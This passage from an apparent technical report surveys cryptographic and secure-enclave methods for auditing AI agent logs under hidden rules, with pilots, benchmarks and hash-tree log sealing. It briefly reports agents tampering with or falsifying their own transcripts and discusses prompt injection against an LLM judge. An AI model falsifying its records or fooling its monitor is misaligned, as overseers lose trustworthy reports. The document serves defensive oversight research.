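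The client, a small single-board computer, encrypted a reading in 2 to 13 milliseconds, depending on the board and the type of key. A developer with a data centre should have no trouble encrypting its events, though it would first need software to turn its transcripts into numbers.

### Can an auditor rely on a result it cannot read?

In both systems the server computes the verdict, but the key holder has to decrypt it. Banno and colleagues designed theirs to withstand a malicious client that tries to discover the rule. A developer under audit may have a reason to fake a good result, which a patient using a glucose monitor does not, and it could misreport the verdict after decrypting it.

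The auditor can't be given the private key, because it has all the encrypted events and could read them. In a driving example from Waga and colleagues, cars encrypt their positions with a public key, a server runs the check, and a road sign holds the private key and receives the result. In an audit, a third organisation could hold the private key and decrypt only the flags. However, it could read the whole log if it colluded with the auditor, so the parties would again depend on two organisations staying independent.

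It seems these protocols could be modified to give the auditor the result without also revealing the data, although Henzinger and colleagues write that they cannot. In each round, the auditor could make up two long random strings, one for "pass" and one for "fail". Under encryption, it would use the flag to select one of them and send the result to the developer, who would decrypt it and send the string back. The auditor would recognise the string and learn the flag. The developer would see only a random string, so it would not learn the result, and it could not swap a "fail" for a "pass" because it would never have seen the other string. It could only refuse to answer, which the auditor would notice.

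This should work in principle with TFHE's encrypted switch, provided the auditor randomises the ciphertext so that its noise leaks no information. But neither group built or timed this version, and it would create a new risk for the developer. A dishonest auditor could select the string using a bit of the log instead of the flag, and so learn one bit of the log per round. Shared decryption keys and proofs of correct decryption are other possible remedies, but neither system includes them.

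### Two secret numbers

Many audit rules compare a number from the log with a limit that the auditor wants to hide, such as a cap on the payments an agent makes in a day. Andrew Yao posed the basic problem in 1982 as two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The system of Waga and colleagues makes the comparison by subtracting a hidden limit from an encrypted reading and extracting the sign of the result.

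Comparisons are also the slow part when two parties use secret sharing instead of homomorphic encryption. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) used secret sharing to check a secret record against a secret formula. They mention testing machine-learning models as a growing use for such methods, but their own tests used altitude records and simulated vehicles. Their score for how well a record satisfies a rule normally uses many maximums and minimums, which require comparisons. They replaced some of these with averages, which rely on additions, which are faster. For 250 readings, this cut the main computation from 1.59 to 1.25 seconds.

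Restricting the rules to those that apply to the whole remaining record, with no time window such as "within 20 seconds", helped much more. The same computation then took 0.13 seconds, or 0.009 seconds with only 10 readings. These times exclude the preparation, which took several seconds even for the restricted rules at 250 readings. For a record of that length, the preparation also produced about 4.2 GB of data, and the parties exchanged another 227 MB during the run.

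### Matching against a secret list

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether an item in the log is on a list, such as known malicious web addresses, stolen files or sanctioned bank accounts. This kind of check is called private set intersection, and a classic method uses the same fact about powers that hides the wiring of a secret circuit. Suppose a public hash function turns a web address into the number 4, and both sides keep only remainders after division by 23. The auditor's secret exponent is 5 and the developer's is 3.

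1. The auditor has the address on its list. It raises 4 to the fifth power, gets 12, and sends it. The developer cubes 12, gets 3, and sends that back.
2. The developer has the same address in its log. It cubes 4, gets 18, and sends it. The auditor raises 18 to the fifth power and also gets 3.
3. The two results agree, so the auditor knows that the address is in both places.

If the log had a different address, with the hash value 9, the developer would send 16 and the auditor would turn it into 6, which matches nothing. The auditor learns which of its items occur in the log, or only how many occur if the developer shuffles its replies in the first step. Real systems use much larger numbers, but a quantum computer could still break this version of the method.

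Homomorphic encryption offers another method, which avoids comparisons completely. Suppose the auditor's list is 17, 42 and 60, and the developer sends an encrypted number x. The auditor computes:

r × (x − 17) × (x − 42) × (x − 60)

Here r is a random nonzero number. If x is on the list, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero. If not, the product is a random number that reveals nothing about the list. This needs a scheme with exact whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, because CKKS would make zero hard to distinguish from almost zero. Again, the key holder sees the result.

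Exact matching is reliable for items with a fixed form, such as account numbers. It fails if a single character changes, so an agent that adds a harmless parameter to a web address would go undetected unless the developer's software first puts all addresses into a standard form.

A log can also be matched as a sequence of steps. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (Rodríguez-Flores, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) compares a private record of a business process with a private model of how the process should run. The server builds a searchable index of every permitted sequence, and the client looks up its own sequence one step at a time. For each lookup, the client sends an encrypted vector with a single 1 at its current position, and the server multiplies this vector by its table to find the next position. The server adds a random number so that the client never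 learns where it is in the index.

Checking a record of nine events took 1.12 minutes on average, which is slow for such a small task. Some of the process's nine steps could happen in any order, so there were 144 permitted sequences. Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues describe their method as fully homomorphic, but their software used lifted ElGamal, a simpler scheme that can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. That is enough because the server can read its own table. The client also learns at each step whether its event fits, so it could reconstruct the permitted sequences by guessing. The researchers limit the number of wrong guesses to make this harder.

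For AI agents, this resembles checking a series of tool calls against a secret list of approved procedures. But agents rarely follow a fixed procedure, and the list would quickly become very long.

### Comparing meanings

An auditor may want to find messages that resemble known attacks, and neither numbers nor exact matches help with that. Developers use embeddings for this, which are vectors that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If all vectors have length 1, the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.96, while two vectors at right angles give 0. Dot products need only multiplication and addition, so CKKS is well suited to them.

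Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, used this method in SealCall, a system that checks an AI agent's tool calls before they happen. An outside company provides the safety check, and the user doesn't want that company to read the agent's instructions, emails or files. The check has these steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as sending a quotation to a customer.
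2. A controller on the user's side collects the user's instructions, the proposed call and relevant parts of the history.
3. It turns them into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. The vector combines a text embedding with simpler facts, such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether an argument appeared earlier in the history.
4. The controller encrypts the vector and sends it to the outside company.
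5. The company computes its dot product with each of up to 32 encrypted examples of unsafe calls, and returns the encrypted scores.
6. The controller decrypts the scores, takes the highest, and blocks the call if it reaches a set threshold.

Finding the highest score and applying the threshold are comparisons, and SealCall leaves both to the controller, where they cost almost nothing.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on calls from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, another public test set for agent safety. After removing duplicates, faulty records and calls with an intermediate label, they had 1,252 calls, of which 535 were unsafe. They measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe calls that the system flags and the share of flagged calls that are unsafe. SealCall scored 0.840, where 1 is perfect, and wrongly flagged 11.2% of safe calls.

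On all 760 test records, which covered several scoring methods, the encrypted check gave the same decision as the unencrypted one. SealCall's largest scoring error was about 0.0000015, so the decisions could have differed only for a call that scored almost exactly at the threshold.

With 256 numbers per vector and 16 unsafe examples, the encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds on one processor thread. Without encryption it took about 19 microseconds, so encryption made it roughly 9,000 times slower. Computing the text embedding took longer than the encrypted scoring, at 0.485 seconds, so the user would notice the slowdown less than the ratio suggests. These times exclude network transfer. The encrypted query was 0.331 MB and the response 0.131 MB. The unsafe examples took up 5.302 MB, but the company needs to receive them only once.

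### A simpler classifier did better

Luo and colleagues also gave the same input to other scoring methods. The times below come from one trained model per method, while the accuracy figures cover all the data:

| Method | F1 | Safe calls wrongly flagged | Encrypted scoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall, similarity to unsafe examples | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s | 0.131 MB |
| Similarity to the average unsafe example | 0.818 | 12.0% | 0.016 s | 0.235 MB |
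| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s | 0.235 MB |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.267 s | 0.131 MB |

Logistic regression, a standard method, multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes a single dot product. It learns from safe calls as well as unsafe ones. It was more accurate than SealCall and four times as fast. SealCall's remaining advantage is that the controller can look up which unsafe example a call resembled, which gives a person something to inspect.

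Luo and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on tool names alone. It reached an F1 of 0.846, compared with 0.812 for the full SealCall system under the same threshold policy, which aimed to flag at most 10% of safe calls. These systems therefore probably rely heavily on which tools tend to appear in unsafe calls in the test data. The formal rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on AgentDojo had a similar problem.

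### What similarity misses

Luo and colleagues built a further test to see whether SealCall responds to what the user has authorised. They made 80 scenarios, each with a safe and an unsafe version that shared the same proposed call and history and differed only in the authorisation. For instance, the user's instructions might permit a message to a particular recipient in one version but not in the other. Each version came in two wordings, so every scenario required four decisions.

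SealCall did not get all four right in any of the 80 scenarios, and neither did any other method tested on them, including logistic regression. Random guessing would have got all four right in about five scenarios. The systems did worse than chance because they barely distinguish the two versions, so they tend to give both the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them. Even within a single wording, SealCall told the safe version from the unsafe one in only about 1% of scenarios.

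The test is artificial because its scenarios follow two sentence patterns, and a small program written for those patterns got every case right. The systems had not been trained on such cases, and Luo and colleagues name better handling of authorisation as future work. In a separate test, rewording the task without changing its meaning made little difference to SealCall's accuracy.

Still, this failure is expected from a similarity score. "Send the price list to Smith, not Jones" and "Send the price list to Jones, not Smith" have nearly the same words and the same topic, so their embeddings are close together. Whether a message to Jones is allowed depends on one detail, but a similarity score averages over all the details. A formal rule does much better if the log records who authorised what, because it only has to match the recipient against the authorised one.

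Similarity scores are better suited to finding events that deserve a closer look, such as messages that resemble known fraud attempts. An auditor should not treat a low score as evidence that an agent stayed within its authority.

### From proposed calls to stored logs

SealCall checks an agent's calls before the agent makes them, on behalf of the agent's user. Luo and colleagues did not test extending it to audits of stored logs. In such an audit, the developer would take the controller's place, convert each saved event into an embedding vector and encrypt it, and the auditor would compute the scores. At 0.176 seconds per event, a thousand events would take about three minutes, plus the time to compute the embeddings.

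SealCall encrypts the unsafe examples so that an outsider who copies them can't read them. An auditor who runs the computation itself could use its own examples unencrypted, which would make some parts easier. *GoldenRetriever* (2026), which describes a system for searching documents with encrypted queries, leaves its document vectors unencrypted and notes that this needs fewer multiplications in a row and adds less noise than encrypting both the queries and the vectors.

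The result would be harder to handle in an audit than in SealCall, where the user's controller reads the scores to protect that user. In an audit, the developer would see how close each event came to each secret example, and with enough chosen queries it could work out the examples. The auditor could avoid this by applying the threshold under encryption and letting the developer decrypt only a disguised flag, but that would bring back the computationally heavy comparison. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) takes a step in this direction by keeping its verdict encrypted. It also measures similarity, in its case to check encrypted prompts for attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards. It is part of a system that runs the whole language model under encryption, which takes much more computation.

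As with a classifier, the auditor would have to trust the developer to compute the embeddings honestly. The ciphertext would still be valid if the developer left out part of the history or encrypted the vector of a harmless event instead.

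## Can secure hardware do the check instead?

The cryptographic methods covered so far keep the log in a form that the checking computer can't read, which is why they struggle with free text. An enclave is an area of the processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Ordinary software inside it can decrypt the log and run almost any check, including a language model that reads whole transcripts, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chip.

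### How an enclave replaces the referee

Cloud administrators can normally read anything in their machines' memory. An enclave prevents this with encryption. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave stores in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software outside the enclave can't read the key, whatever its privileges. Early enclaves protected part of a single program. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models.

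Encryption isn't enough by itself, because the program in the enclave could simply send the log to somebody else. Both sides need to know which program is running, and attestation tells them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the general procedure. Applied to a log, it would work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a checking program and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes.
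2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the checking program, hashes the next layer before handing over control.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. Each side sends it a random number. The chip puts the public key, the hashes and the random number into a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to secrets built in at the factory.
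4. Each side checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expected. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts its log so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with its rule.
6. The enclave runs the check, sends the flag to the auditor and shuts down.

Running the check inside a secure enclave gives the same result as the ideal referee with a hidden specification, as long as the enclave works and the checking program does what both sides think it does.

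A matching hash is of little use if nobody knows what the program contains. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer above the chip's own firmware to have a reproducible build, meaning anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file. Even then, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out, attestation shows which code the machine loaded but not whether that code is correct.

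The hash also has to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service and found 28 issues, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The service loaded some configuration files after taking the hash, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to make the enclave run other code without changing the hash. WhatsApp has since fixed this, but Gloria Z thinks incomplete hashes are perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail (*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026).

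Trask and colleagues write that secure hardware still requires trusting the cloud provider and the chip maker not to collude, because breaking the guarantees would take both. This may slightly understate the risk. Gloria Z notes that anyone who obtains the maker's signing keys can, in principle, produce a valid report for any program without having the chip. Outsiders also can't inspect how a chip was designed and manufactured, which Gloria Z considers the biggest problem with using enclaves in AI governance.

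### A language model as the judge

Formal rules did badly on harms that depend on what a text means, such as deception or bad advice. A language model can judge these cases, but it has to run somewhere it can read the text. Running it under encryption is too slow. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) estimates that homomorphic encryption and secure computation slow computation by two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them impractical for interactive use of large models. If the developer runs the model itself, it learns the auditor's questions. If the model ran in a secure hardware enclave, neither side would see the other's material.

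Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that people need secure computation because they lack a third party everyone trusts, and that a capable model could fill that role. The two sides would agree on a model, a prompt, and the allowed inputs and outputs. In one example, which is close to an AI audit, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its users' data unsafely, but the business doesn't want to reveal its code. Both approve a prompt that asks exactly this question, the model reads the code and the database, and the system can output only "YES" or "NO".

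The argument depends on three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one case to the next, the system must fix in advance where information can go, and the model must be both able and trustworthy enough for the task. A model can meet the first condition by starting each case afresh, whereas a human referee would remember what they read. The two sides can therefore rely on the system to prevent leaks instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

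A garbled circuit comes with a proof that it computes the agreed function. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that using a model instead gives up this guarantee, because no exact function defines the correct answer to a question such as "did the agent mislead its reviewer?" They also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash a question with a definite answer, whether a colouring of a network gave different colours to every pair of connected points. The model was right only 35% of the time. It recognised 14% of the correct colourings, although 83% of the colourings it approved were correct.

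That model is long out of date, and the prompt may have confused it by numbering the colours from 1 to 3 but using 0, 1 and 2 in an example. Still, the model succeeded more often at writing a correct program for the task. This suggests that an auditor should leave counting and ordering to ordinary code, as Alamdari and colleagues did when they had models label events and a formal monitor apply the rule.

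### An auditor in a box

A 2026 project called "auditor in a box" built a working version of this idea. The two sides write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either Python code or a prompt for a named open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine. Both sides sign the plan and send their encrypted data to the enclave, which runs exactly that plan and releases only what the plan allows.

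Suppose the rule is that no agent may mislead its reviewer. The plan could start with a script that finds every exchange between an agent and a reviewer. The model would then answer a yes-or-no question about each one, and a final script would output 1 if any answer was yes. The final script is important because it's ordinary code that can only output 0 or 1, whatever the model writes.

Agreeing on the wording takes work, and the designers compare it to negotiating a contract. They want tools that show both sides how a prompt behaves on sample data before either side signs. Since both sides can read the plan, the auditor has to supply any secret question as a private input. One example plan does this and also checks whether the secret prompts stay within a published policy.

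The designers also describe a recurring audit, the closest of their uses to checking a developer's logs. An outside evaluator works inside the company for a while, learns which questions are worth asking and turns them into plans. The box might then release one bit a week, and the evaluator would return from time to time to check that it still receives the company's real data. The prototype has run example plans from start to finish on real enclave hardware, but it is still a demonstration.

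### How the judge can fail

Text in the log can manipulate the model that judges it (prompt injection). The enclave does not prevent this, because it would correctly certify that the agreed model produced the answer even if instructions in the log had made that answer wrong.

Open-weight models make such attacks easier to prepare. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an adversary can search offline for text that reliably fools an open model. A developer could do this, and the agents under audit might also try, since many of the OpenAI agents in METR's dataset showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. A closed model would be harder to practise on, but at least one side would then have to trust a model it can't examine. The two sides could instead use five models from different makers and take a majority vote, though the same text sometimes fools several models.

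Honest misjudgements will be more common than attacks, and auditor in a box has an appeals process for them. Its designers argue that if a flag is wrong, there must be some context that would show it. The developer has a limited time to submit that context, and the enclave evaluates it using prompts that both sides have signed. A public ledger records every appeal, including failed ones, so there is a record if a developer keeps resubmitting slightly altered evidence.

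This process seems sensible for a public rule, but nobody appeals when the judge misses a violation, because the auditor doesn't know there is anything to contest. It also doesn't work well with a hidden specification. To defend itself, the developer has to know which event caused the flag and roughly what the objection was, which reveals a good deal about the rule. An auditor might have to retire each hidden rule after its first serious dispute.

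A judge that answers in sentences can also leak the log. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which several parties ask private questions about another party's document. Duddu and He ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and found that putting a model in an enclave did not stop it from repeating sensitive details in its answers. They then trained the models to avoid this, and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if it reveals sensitive details.

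Duddu and He report negligible leakage with these defences, but the result warrants some caution. Their second model was Qwen3-8B, and they used another copy of it to check answers for paraphrased leaks, so both copies may well miss the same leaks. The system also received a list of the sensitive words in advance, and the documents were mostly Wikipedia passages. A developer could hardly list every secret in millions of tokens of agent transcripts, so a fixed yes-or-no output looks safer for logs.

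### The 2024 pilot

Organisations have already used enclaves to test AI models, though not to check stored logs. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data its owners don't share, ran the first of these trials with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret one, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret test.

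Each organisation set up its own server with the real material and a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using the fake versions. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code without seeing each other's data. The code then ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services. The researcher who started the test received the result, and the enclave shut down.

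With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on what to run took most of the rest. Participants said they had to deal with too much technical detail and would have liked something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

The trial hid less than a real audit would need to. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. The model's architecture was also visible. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the trial didn't protect any organisation's actual secrets. The trial did show that a government body and an AI company could agree on a computation and run it on shared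 hardware.

### The 2026 pilots

Two pilots using real secrets followed in August 2026. In one, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

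Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave that ran on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 in Google's own cloud. In the first pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its staff judged them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts.

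The evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker than the announcement suggests. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, disclose three shortcomings:

- AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code. The software that runs Gemini contains proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
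- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote code that AVERI couldn't read, and helped to certify that the enclave was genuine. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The usual assurance is that a cloud provider has no reason to cheat, but here the provider was also the company under test. An evaluator who distrusted Google would have had to accept a fair amount without being able to check it.

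The attestation problem may be the easiest to solve. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* on a 2025 security assessment that Google commissioned, the same cloud platform also works with an independent verification service from Intel. The proprietary code is a harder problem because any leading developer would probably face it too.

Trask and colleagues give no test scores and didn't measure how much the enclave slowed the model down. Their figure for the slowdown, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. Duddu and He cite a similar figure, under 7%, from earlier benchmarks. The slowdown is probably small for a model that fits on one GPU, but the largest models need many GPUs, a case Trask and colleagues leave for future work. They say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, as they were in 2024.

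### Publishing a result that others can check

The pilots gave their results to the evaluators. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system whose results outsiders can also verify. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and data. It then publishes the statement in a public register, where anyone can confirm the model's score on the test without seeing either the model or the test.

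A log check could work the same way, with a hash of the log in place of the hash of the model. If the auditor later wanted to show a court or regulator which rule it had applied, it could reveal the rule, and anyone could check it against the published hash. The auditor would have to add random data to a short rule before hashing it, since otherwise the developer could guess likely rules and compare their hashes.

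Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no access to GPUs. To fit the available memory, they used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the model on ordinary processors and on a GPU:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge accuracy |
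|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's table shows that the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with ordinary processors that had no enclave.

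With the same number of cores, the enclave made the model only about 10% slower. The price more than doubled because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine to get four cores for the enclave. The rest of the gap comes from running without a GPU. They expected a version on GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use, and judging by the NVIDIA figures, even this may be too high.

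### Approving code without reading it

An enclave is only as safe as the code it runs, so both sides would normally read all of that code first. This is a problem when the code is secret. Even the size of a model's weights or serving code can be sensitive, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services.

Trask and colleagues propose a way to approve secret code. Every program is made up of smaller operations, and at some level these are too basic to be secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The owner shows the other side most of the code and blacks out the rest. Software in the enclave then checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side can't tell what the hidden code computes, but it knows the code can't send its data anywhere. Google's proprietary components couldn't pass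 this check in the August pilots.

An auditor's rule should pass much more easily because it's much smaller. The restricted-file rule, for example, needs only the operators AND, OR and NOT. The auditor could black out its two formulas, and the enclave would confirm that they use no other operators.

Treating the rule as data would be simpler still. The enclave would run a public program that takes any circuit, formula or prompt as a secret input and applies it to the log, much as Koll and colleagues' circuit takes a secret formula. Both sides could then read all of the program's code. The program would have to run for a fixed time, as Koll and colleagues recommend for theirs. Duddu and He fixed the running time of their language models by padding every answer to the same length, then removing the padding.

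Hiding a specification in an enclave may also be easier than hiding a benchmark. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had to let Google's secret code handle AVERI's secret prompts. In a log check, the developer supplies only data, so its model and serving code can stay outside the enclave, and no code that the auditor can't read would handle the auditor's rule. This is an inference from the design, since neither pilot tried a log check.

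A hidden rule would still be a risk to the developer. A list of permitted operations stops the rule from copying the log to another server, but it doesn't restrict what the flag can reveal. A rule made up entirely of harmless comparisons could raise its flag whenever the log mentions a planned merger. Somebody has to check what a hidden rule tests for as well as where it can send data.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest another option, in which a public model reads the secret code inside the enclave and reports whether it breaks any of the other side's conditions. They call this a soft guarantee. It would cover code too complicated for a list of permitted operations, but the code's owner could try to mislead the model with a comment in the code.

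### What the attacks on enclaves show

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. In 2025 they published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from enclaves by tampering with the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, so a complete fix will need new hardware. TEE.fail obtained a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, and the other side would send its secrets to that machine.

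Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips using software alone. NVIDIA's protection for GPUs depends on an Intel or AMD enclave to control the GPU, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists flaws that researchers have found in both the GPU protection and these enclaves.

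The standard reply is that the makers never promised to stop physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the design assumes whoever hosts the machine won't tamper with the hardware, and argues that the recent attacks confirm the assumption is necessary. NVIDIA's design isn't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks either. AMD has added protection against some of the weaknesses but not all. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker who can't reach the machine can't carry out the physical attacks, so a well-guarded data centre offers real protection.

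This reply is convincing for a hospital that rents a server from a cloud company, because the company has little to gain from breaking into it. It's less convincing for an audit of an AI developer that owns the data centre, because the guards work for the party with the strongest reason to look inside. For the same reason, the enclave in the August pilots protected AVERI's prompts better against rogue employees and careless handling than against a decision by Google itself to read them.

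Whether an enclave on the developer's premises is good enough depends on what kind of cheating the auditor wants to rule out. Level 2 of the scheme from Brundage and colleagues assumes the company's good faith, so such an enclave would probably be enough. At level 4, which drops that assumption, the machine would have to be somewhere the developer can't reach, run by a host that neither side controls, and the developer would have to let an encrypted copy of its log leave the building.

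A broken enclave would also do more damage than most failures of the cryptographic methods, because it holds the readable log and the readable rule together. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. They note that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, since an attacker needs to break only one machine to read both the log and the rule.

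Secret sharing could reverse that trade-off. If each of the three computers in the protocol by Karimi and colleagues ran in an enclave from a different maker, an attacker would need to break two enclaves to read the log, though only one to read the rule. But the computers would have to work on shares again, so they couldn't run a large language model at a useful speed.

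## How does the auditor know that the log is true and complete?

Like the ideal referee, all the methods described so far accept whatever log the developer supplies, so a false log can produce a false pass. Take the restricted-file rule again, and suppose an agent did the following:

1. It read a restricted file.
2. It sent a message outside.
3. A human approved.
4. It sent another message outside.

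The second step broke the rule, because nobody had approved yet. The log could hide this in four ways:

- **Altered entries.** The developer later swaps entries 2 and 3, so that the approval seems to come before both messages.
- **Omitted entries.** The developer removes entry 2, or its software never recorded it.
- **Entries from a different model.** The log contains a clean run by some other model under the name of the one being audited.
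- **Entries falsified by the AI system.** The agent tampers with the record of its own actions. METR and Redwood Research found in 2026 that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

Cryptography protects well against alterations and partly against substituted models, but much less against omissions and entries that were false from the start.

### Fixing the entries in place

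The developer can prevent later changes to the log by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes the data at that moment without revealing them. The usual method is to hash each entry together with a long random number, called a salt. The salt stops the auditor from guessing the entry. The developer publishes the hash and keeps the entry and the salt, and it can't later find a different entry with the same hash.

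A hash tree combines many of these hashes into one. The developer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains, the root. Real hashes are usually 256 bits long. For a small example, suppose the four entries have the hashes 14, 62, 35 and 81, and that two numbers a and b combine into the last two digits of a² + 3b:

| Order of the entries | First pair | Second pair | Root |
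|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 14, 62, 35, 81 | 82 | 68 | 28 |
| Entries 2 and 3 swapped: 14, 35, 62, 81 | 01 | 87 | 62 |

If the developer has published the root 28, it can't pass off the swapped log as the original. With this formula, the developer could easily find another log with the same root, but nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash under a standard function such as SHA-256.

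The developer can also prove that a single entry is in the log without showing the rest. For entry 3, it reveals the entry, its salt and the numbers 81 and 82. The auditor computes 35 from the entry and the salt, then 68, then 28. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this proof. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such trees for recording agents' actions, cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 KB.

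Because a log keeps growing, the developer has to publish a new root at intervals, perhaps every hour. In an append-only ledger, it also proves that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify secure websites, works like this. A simpler alternative is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the previous one as well as the new entry:

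hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

*Mandato* (2026) describes a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents. The system uses a chain of this kind and seals batches of entries with timestamped tree roots.

Somebody other than the developer must hold the roots, since otherwise the developer could edit the log and rebuild the whole tree. Even then, the operator of a ledger can show different histories to different readers (a split view) or present an old version as the latest one (a rollback), as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Readers can catch both by comparing the roots they have received or by relying on independent witnesses. A developer that publishes a root every hour also has up to an hour to edit each entry.

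### What a sealed log leaves open

A published root proves that nobody has changed the log since, but not that the entries were true when the developer made them. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes this point about companies that fine-tune models for clients, and checks the sealed records by re-running randomly chosen training steps. In the example above, a developer could drop entry 2 before hashing and still get a valid tree with three entries. The tree would also be valid if an agent had written a false entry.

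*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signed log entries and their published hashes can never establish compliance. An action omitted from the log changes neither, so the auditor sees the same evidence whether or not the action took place. But one authentic entry that shows a forbidden action is enough to establish a violation, provided the auditor has the complete list of permissions.

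Designers of agent logs disagree on whether to guarantee completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that completeness is not one of its goals, while *Mandato* says that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify completeness without trusting the operator. However, this verification can detect a missing entry only if it was removed after being added to the chain.

Who keeps the log matters more than how they seal it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result is what we would expect from the proof. Outside records also help defend against agents that tamper with their own transcripts. A server that receives an agent's tool calls can record them, and the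 agent can't change that record without breaking into the server.

### Tying the check to the sealed log

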